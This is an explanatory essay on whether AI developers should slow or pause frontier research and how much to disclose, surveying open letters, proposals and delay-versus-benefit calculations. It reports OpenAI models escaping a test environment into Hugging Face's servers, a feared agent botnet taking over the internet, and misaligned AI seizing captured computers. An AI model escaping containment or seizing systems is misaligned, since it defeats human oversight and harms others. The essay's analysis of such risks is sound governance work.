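# Whether AI developers should stop or slow frontier research, and whether to warn the public or keep quiet

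## What are the choices before people who expect AGI soon?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all of them. Many of the people who build today's strongest systems expect AGI within years, and a good number of them also think it could go badly wrong, even causing human extinction. Anyone who holds both beliefs must decide whether to stop, slow or continue building the most capable systems. They must also decide how much to tell the public about their fears and about what already exists inside the companies.

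The systems in question are frontier models, which match or exceed the highest capability reached so far. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers feed a very large neural network an enormous quantity of text and other data, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more frequent. The company then tests the model and uses it in-house (internal deployment) before releasing it to customers.

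Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say that developers use a model internally for weeks to months before releasing it. A model can do damage before it is released. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

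Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. It ranges from help with code to a process with no human involvement, and the industry is now somewhere between the two. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, according to Business Standard.

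If a better model speeds up the research that yields the next model, each gain shortens the wait for the following one. The checks that people carry out (testing, securing and studying how the model works) do not speed up unless someone works to make them faster. Fist and Khan describe two ways this could lead to harm. Dangerous capabilities would arrive before the defences against them, and humans would oversee less of the research. They cannot rule out jumps in capability every week, or even every day, as large as the one to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed the US government in April 2026.

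They also list what might prevent it, including a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns to research, and the possibility that progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, won't carry over to messier ones. They note that as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI's capability index showed no recent speed-up. So nobody knows yet how strong the loop will be, and the argument over slowing down is largely about what to do under that uncertainty.

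### Degrees of restraint

"Slowing down AI" can refer to many different actions. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists three kinds: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting a category of work until people are highly confident it is safe. Concrete proposals range from delaying a product launch to a permanent ban.

| Step | What stops | What can continue | Smallest party that can take it |
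|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Customers' access to a finished model | Training, research, internal deployment | One company |
| Pause one training run | Work on one model | All other runs, there and elsewhere | One company |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later models, for a set time after training | Testing, release, other uses | One company |
| Research compute cap | Capability research beyond a set amount of computing power | Research under the cap, service to customers | One company |
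| Moratorium | A stated activity, such as all frontier training, at many parties | Use of existing models, safety research | An industry by agreement, or one state within its borders |
| Lasting ban | Development of a whole class of systems, with no fixed end | AI outside that class | One state within its borders; several states for a worldwide ban |

Holding back a release, the mildest step, does little about recursive self-improvement, because the company can go on using the model in its own research. The gap between what the company has and what the public has then widens, which Fist and Khan list as a separate danger because it concentrates power. The waiting period and the research compute cap affect recursive self-improvement directly, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a withheld release.

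Most company leaders who spoke in favour of restraint in 2026 used the word "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Business Standard's examples of pacing include delaying a large training run, holding back a release, limiting access to particularly dangerous capabilities, and requiring more outside evaluation before work proceeds. Fist and Khan propose a narrower approach. They would define thresholds for the automated research activities that carry severe risk, then give companies incentives to move people and computing power from those activities into safety research or into applying existing AI more widely. Total innovation need not fall under this plan, though they concede that much depends on the implementation.

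A single researcher cannot impose any of the steps in the table, but Grace lists options for individuals that include declining to advance the field, persuading colleagues or funders to do the same, and helping to organise researchers who think their own work could be lethal. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the companies were racing to build systems they might be unable to control. A company can take the first four steps itself, and OpenAI took at least one of them when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. An industry can adopt common rules, subject to competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who favours a coordinated slowdown, named antitrust as one of the obstacles.

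One government acting alone can compel developers, as the United States had already done by the summer of 2026, though it had no settled scheme for doing so. Nolan writes that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But a government's orders apply only within its borders, so a rule that binds developers in both America and China needs at least those two governments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the two would be enough to begin with.

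### What can stay secret

A company or researcher can also decide separately whether to conceal or disclose each of at least five things: the belief that AI is dangerous, the current capabilities of the best models, incidents, the existence of a whole project, and technical details, including model weights.

Saying that AGI may be near doesn't show rivals how to build it, yet people inside AI companies have not always felt free to say so. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* covers a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns outside their companies. Developers also choose whether to disclose what their models can do. Anthropic revealed Mythos's capabilities in April 2026 while it was still unreleased, though it could have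 kept quiet and continued using the model. The developer may not be the only one who can decide whether to report an incident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own tests.

Concealing a whole project is the most drastic form of secrecy, and the usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. A firm that needs customers, investors and thousands of staff would struggle to copy that, while a government might not. Unlike everything else on the list, technical details let others build the technology. Physics offers a precedent for withholding them. According to Grace, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s for journals to verify nuclear results and record who had found them first, but hold back the details so that Germany could not use them.

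A person's position on one of the five choices does not determine their position on the others. Grace's list includes both people going on television to say that AI is becoming dangerous and laboratories publishing less research. These are compatible, because people can share their belief that AI is dangerous while withholding their research methods. Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026) records that the company did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone may download, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated his fears about their misuse. That July, Amodei signed a public letter about the dangers of automated AI research.

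### Why the two decisions are linked

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if one of two laboratories races, it gains an advantage G and its rival loses G, whatever the rival does. Suppose also that each laboratory that races adds q to the probability of a catastrophe in which everyone would lose L. Each laboratory then does better by racing as long as G is larger than q × L. But if both race, the advantages cancel out and each has an expected loss of 2 × q × L, so both would have done better to hold back.

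The laboratories can avoid a race in two ways. If both come to believe that q × L is larger than G, neither wants to race, so nobody has to police them. Grace describes this case when she observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand. If they don't both believe this, each needs an enforceable agreement and a way to verify that the other keeps it.

Both ways out depend on disclosure. People revise their estimates of q when they hear the reasons for alarm, but a laboratory also needs to know that its rivals have revised theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is partly intended to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. An enforceable agreement also requires visibility into training runs and internal deployment, which companies guard as trade secrets. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants to start with domestic transparency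 on these points, since voters and officials cannot decide the pace of development without seeing it.

But the same disclosures can also raise G. Every competitor and defence ministry that hears AGI is close learns that it is worth pursuing, and a demonstration of a new capability shows them that it can be done. Someone who wants restraint may therefore have reasons both to speak and to stay silent, depending on which of the five things is at issue and who is listening.

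### Public calls for restraint, 2000 to July 2026

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made much of this argument before there was an AI industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine in April 2000, Joy (2000) feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let small groups, or self-replicating machines, cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to give up biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty then extended to other countries. He expected verification to conflict with commercial secrecy, and he wanted scientists to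 blow the whistle even if it harmed them personally. He wrote that the public knew little about the dangers because "there is no profit in publicizing" them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril*. Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Governments did not give up any of the three fields.

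In an essay of 22 December 2022, Grace complained that the people most worried about AI had still barely discussed slowing it. Her acquaintances would consider designing a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, but they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a great many people. They told her that a slowdown would let reckless developers win the race, that agreement with large and hostile countries was out of reach, and that campaigning for one would alienate friends in the AI labs. She replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, and cited human cloning, nuclear energy and a ban on American trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about restraint under military rivalry, for which nuclear non-proliferation is her better example.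 She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, dates the letter to 22 March, and the press reported on it on 29 March. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if this could not be arranged. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter gave no method for verifying the pause. The signatories named by The Decoder included Elon Musk,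 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers. The number of signatories later reached 31,810. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, lowered over time, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article came up at a White House press briefing, and the airstrike passage drew much of the criticism, some of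 it from people who shared his fears but thought disaster far less likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, still holds a version of this position and now calls for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

The next statement had broader support but demanded no specific measures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the signatories agreed on one sentence, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton; Meta's leaders did not. Signing did not commit anyone to restraint. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense to him when people proposed it in 2023,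 because that year's models were too weak to be very dangerous or to teach researchers much.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Fortune (2025) listed Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak among the signatories, along with Prince Harry and Meghan, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards, and by August 2026 there were 134,015. No state has enacted the prohibition. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how anyone would measure public support.

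"Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of companies building frontier models. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They warned that capabilities might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not have to endorse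 a slowdown now.

That wording brought together people who disagree. The blogger Zvi collected their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, whereas a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of MIRI found the text evasive. He argued that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting to get so many senior names. He also reproduced Andrew Trask's calculation, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.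 The letter is therefore good evidence of the leadership's views but weaker evidence of the workforce's, since most employees did not sign and nobody has surveyed their reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety went further. In a letter of their own (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called on the companies to begin pacing together and said this coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down when safeguards fall behind, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each voiced support.

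## What would extra time be worth, and what would it cost?

The argument for slowing down AI has three premises: safety work takes time, capabilities are advancing faster than that work, and people would use any extra time well. If all three hold, delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on what people lose by waiting. Diseases would go uncured for longer, and poor countries would stay poor for longer.

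Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a careful version of the argument for extra time in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. The argument doesn't require disaster to be likely. If developers at some stage lack the time to make sure that their next systems won't destroy humanity, they will fail. AI models that do safety research can shorten the time needed, but not to zero. Someone might accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, and still oppose slowing down. Carlsmith says that their position for those cases amounts to "our plan is to die".

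He wants society to develop the means to slow or stop frontier research, so that it can use them if the evidence shows that it must, but he does not call for a stop now. He would have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before going on to the next, rather than pause once for a long time. Regulators could adjust the standard if, for instance, unapproved projects were catching up. Such a scheme needs a way to approve work as well as forbid it, and it must allow safety research on the models themselves, since that research is the main reason for gaining time.

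Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to think capability is outrunning safety. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which he says is mainly because models now help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that behave as badly but are more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The acceleration is disputable, because Epoch AI's index showed none as of August. The attack is firmer evidence, because it actually happened and OpenAI did not stop its agents in time.

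### What would developers do with a year?

Amodei thinks developers could not have made good use of a pause in 2023. He compares studying the alignment risks of that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the ends its developers intend.) But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

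This is a good reason to expect a year of delay to achieve more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, but a weaker reason to think the earlier delay would have achieved nothing. Amodei also wants time for the public to deliberate about AI, and legislatures could have started that deliberation in 2023, regardless of what models could do then.

Others think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues doubt that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. They considered the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, but call those plans nebulous. They would pause AI research and development as soon as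 possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

The two sides disagree about how alignment research progresses. Amodei thinks it resembles engineering, in that better models give researchers better material to study, and careful developers find faults and fix them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. Lifland's estimate makes sense if the hard part is knowing in advance whether methods tested on today's models will still work on a system far more capable than its testers. The value of extra time depends on how quickly the risk falls. A 20 per cent risk that halves every year is down to 5 per cent after two years, while one that falls by a tenth every year takes about thirteen years to get there.

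Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether safeguards will keep doing so as systems advance, and it is hard to see how a test on present models could settle that.

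Carlsmith's view falls between these two. He expects the first years of a slowdown to bring large gains, since researchers would start with the easiest problems, but he thinks the time needed depends on who does the research. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so they may need a very long time if the problem is hard and they must solve it without AI help. AI systems could do the work much faster if people can make them trustworthy and the rules of the slowdown allow them enough computing power. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want to use the time to raise human intelligence first and have the enhanced people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any plan that relies on enhancing people to take more than a decade, because scientists must develop the enhancement and produce the enhanced people, who must then do the research at the speed of a human brain.

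Measures that sound substantial may also gain little time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain two or three days. These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges, but they are far short of the year or two on which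 Amodei's argument depends. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

### What does waiting cost?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, a delay means more families will lose someone in the same way. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day.

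A delay would also postpone economic gains. If AI raised the growth of world output from 3 per cent a year to 10, a one-year delay would leave output about 6 per cent lower in every later year of the boom. For people in rich countries that is a modest loss, since they would reach the same income a year later. But someone without clean water or basic medicine may die before the benefits arrive.

A pause in training new frontier models would leave existing models in use, and hospitals and drug companies are still learning to apply them. Carlsmith therefore counts a benefit against a slowdown only if it requires the more dangerous systems. Some advocates of restraint hope that specialised AI tools could supply most of what people want from superintelligence, but Carlsmith suspects they would have to give up more than they expect.

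Societies already accept deaths from delay in medicine. Grace notes that strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide during the American ban on trials of vaccines against it, and that many people died of covid while vaccines went through trials. These cases don't show that regulators were right to put caution first. Grace also suspects that some people who oppose delay have a less impartial motive. If they expect AI to make lives much longer, they may find it painful to belong to the last generation that misses out.

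### When does a year's delay pay?

Suppose that AI would either end all deaths as soon as it arrived or, if it went wrong, kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 0.7 per cent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

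Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year, *P* the risk from launching now, and *Q* the risk from launching after another year's work. If developers launch now, the expected share of survivors is 1 − *P*. If they wait a year, it is (1 − *d*) × (1 − *Q*). Waiting is better exactly when *P* − *Q* is larger than *d* × (1 − *Q*).

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it to 16 per cent, a gain of four points. The second year gains 3.2 points, the third 2.6, and the eighth 0.8, which just outweighs the deaths during a year of waiting. The ninth would gain 0.67 points, which is too little to outweigh them. So developers should wait eight years and launch at a risk of 3.4 per cent. Some 480 million people would have died in the meantime, but the expected share of today's population that survives would have risen from 80 to 91 per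 cent.

The best length of delay depends on the assumptions. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a year of waiting loses half as many lives, and the best delay grows from eight years to eleven. A lag between the launch and the cures matters less than one might expect, because even if hospitals need five years to deliver the cures, delaying the launch by a year still postpones them by one year. The rate at which safety work lowers the risk matters most. If safety work doesn't lower the risk at all, waiting saves nobody, however dangerous the launch is, and the only choice is between launching now and never launching.

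### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to work this out for living people. He asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to maximise their remaining life. He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and kept it there, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97 per cent.

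That figure has attracted much of the attention, but it depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Nor can the figure be used to decide when to launch, because someone who could launch at a lower risk next year may do better to wait.

Bostrom therefore accounts for safety progress. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best wait is 8.1 months when the risk falls by a tenth each year and 2.6 years when it halves each year. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and often when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and falls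 at a moderate or slow rate.

Eight months is far less than the simple calculation above would allow, mainly because of the death rate. Bostrom assumes that the same share of people die in each of the 40 remaining years, which gives 2.5 per cent a year. Carlsmith uses 0.75 per cent, close to the actual death rate, and thinks Bostrom's figure is importantly too high, though he says he hasn't fully traced the difference between them. For a delay of a few years, the actual rate seems the better guide, because the world's population is young and most of its deaths lie decades ahead. Over a delay of several decades, today's population would age and its death rate would climb, so Bostrom's figure would become more accurate. With 0.7 per cent instead of 2.5, the break-even rule gives a delay of about eleven years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

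His other assumptions matter most when safety progress is slow. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best delay changes as follows:

- It rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years if people care 3 per cent less about each later year.
- It drops to nothing if, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now.
- It returns to 1.1 years if people also value each extra year somewhat less than the one before.

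When the risk halves each year, the answer stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years under all of these assumptions. So people who expect slow progress should trust the model's output least, even though they most need an exact model.

Bostrom also asks when a delay should come. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once developers have the finished system, he expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks to months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then delay wide use for some months or a few years. This argument partly resembles Amodei's remark about bacteria, and Grace recorded a version of it in 2022 as a common objection to slowing down early. It assumes that people will still be in control when they reach the stopping point and will agree to stop. Fast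 recursive self-improvement would make both harder. Carlsmith gives a different reason to pause earlier, if at all. More advanced models may put biological weapons within reach of more people, so a pause becomes more dangerous the later it starts.

A fixed launch date is a poor plan if tests can reveal how safe a system is. In another version of the model, developers do not know the initial risk and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The best policy in this version is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that such tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

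The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so people who give priority to the worst-off have a reason to favour speed. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country can wait for better odds. Averages across the whole population leave out this conflict, and they also leave out the problem of consent, since a launch that kills everyone would include people who would have chosen to wait among its victims.

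Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration even though its calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse the interests of existing people as the correct standard. He thinks they are one part of a fuller moral view, and he wanted to see what that part implies.

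### Counting future generations

The answer changes greatly if people not yet born also count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued, as he now summarises it, that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That reduction would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

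Any real delay would do more harm than that, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 0.1 per cent chance each year that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation or ruins its future. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, each year without it reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.1 per cent.

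The table applies the break-even rule, in whole years, to a starting risk of 20 per cent.

| What one year of delay costs | Delay that pays if the risk falls by a fifth a year | Delay that pays if it falls by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent of people now alive | 3 years | Less than 1 year |
| 0.7 per cent of people now alive | 8 years | 11 years |
| A 0.1 per cent chance of another existential catastrophe | 17 years | 29 years |
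| A billionth of humanity's future | 79 years | 160 years |

If safety research progresses more slowly, the best length of delay is shorter when waiting has large downsides and longer when the downsides are small. Two people who agree that alignment is hard can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI development should go.

Carlsmith gives future generations heavy weight and calls ignoring them a glaring moral omission. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years and possibly for much longer. But he disagrees with advocates of restraint who would keep waiting at a risk of 1 per cent or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before going on. The arithmetic supports him, because if a year's delay cuts a 1 per cent risk by a tenth, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, barely enough to offset the risk of other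 catastrophes in that year.

Damon Binder reached a similar result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He weighed the danger that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off danger of launching AGI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because they will die anyway if they wait long enough. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, because a technique that makes a launch somewhat safer could persuade a selfish developer to go ahead when he would otherwise have waited.

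### What the economists add

Bostrom's paper summarises several economic models of a related question, how much danger a society should accept for the sake of growth. In 2016 Charles Jones argued that safety is a luxury good, because as people grow richer, another purchase adds less to their lives while another year of life remains just as valuable. A rich society may therefore do well to limit growth or direct its research towards saving lives.

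In 2024 Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. In an invented example, a year at today's income has a welfare of 5. If welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income, a tenfold rise in income takes it to 7.3, which would justify a single gamble with an extinction risk of up to 32 per cent. A hundredfold rise would justify a risk of up to 48 per cent. If welfare instead equals 6 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's, it still starts at 5 but can never pass 6, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above 17 per cent.

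Jones also found that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI lowers death rates. People would then be accepting a risk of death in return for longer lives rather than just extra income, which is worth less to them the richer they get. So a forecast that AI will mostly make people richer supports more caution than a forecast that it will cure ageing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model provides an argument for speed that does not depend on anyone's wish to live longer. He suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may increase the danger in the short run but still improve the odds of long-run survival, because the dangerous period ends sooner. This is an argument against slowing the whole economy. It has less force against slowing only the riskiest AI research,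 since societies could go on getting richer and spending more on safety. The more growth comes to rely on frontier AI, the more the argument would apply to that narrower slowdown too.

### If the others keep going

All of these calculations assume that everyone who could build the dangerous system waits, and resumes when further delay is no longer worthwhile. Real slowdowns would be partial and clumsy. Carlsmith worries most that an international regime would concentrate power. He also lists losing ground to authoritarian states and a build-up of unused progress as possible downsides.

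The value of time also affects whether rivals would be willing to wait. Carlsmith doubts that the AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country has a strong reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Each side then prefers to wait as long as the other waits, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If waiting lowered the risk only from 50 per cent to 45, the benefits of winning could easily tempt either side to rush. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the other does.

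## Could a slowdown raise the risk it is meant to lower?

A delay that yields no safety progress only postpones AI's benefits. Critics commonly raise six stronger objections, all of which hold that slowing down would itself make a catastrophe more likely. Many of these critics also fear AI. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. The organisers found nobody to defend the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed the letter.

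Some participants wanted to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, some wanted to pause until regulators were ready, and some wanted a total stop. The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed all three. Her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argued that governments would probably never agree on a worldwide pause and that it would do harm if they did. It also discussed the case she thought more realistic, in which one or more Western countries pause and the rest of the world carries on.

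### A sudden jump at the end

Even if companies stop training larger models, chipmakers will keep producing more computing power per dollar, and researchers will keep finding algorithms that need less of it for the same result. Critics call the build-up of these unused gains an overhang. When the pause ends, companies can apply them all in their next training runs, so capabilities may jump.

Suppose hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. After three years, the same budget buys the equivalent of about 74 times as much training (1.4³ × 3³). The figure depends heavily on what the pause includes.

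| What stops for three years | What goes on improving | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Hardware and algorithms | 74-fold |
| Large training runs and hardware development | Algorithms | 27-fold |
| Large training runs and algorithmic research | Hardware | 2.7-fold |
| All three | Nothing | None |

The assumed rates are slightly higher than published estimates. Belrose cites an estimate that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth by a factor of 1.32 a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine months, about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, with wide uncertainty. At these rates the jump is 37-fold. But both estimates are from before AI models did much of the research. If automation raised algorithmic progress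 to fivefold a year, a three-year pause on training alone would end in a 343-fold jump.

A pause would probably lower both rates somewhat, since chipmakers would lose some customers and researchers could not test new algorithms at full scale. Three years of ordinary progress at 4.2 times a year would also produce a 74-fold gain, and companies would have raised their budgets too. AI would therefore have advanced at least as far without a pause, so the harm of the jump comes from its suddenness. Belrose thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lies in sudden jumps, because developers can then no longer use well-tested models to help check slightly stronger ones. If the danger depends mainly on how capable the systems are rather than how quickly they improved, an overhang does much less harm.

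In the online discussion of Grace's essay, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the related worry that better hardware and algorithms also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because it can do more with any computers it captures.

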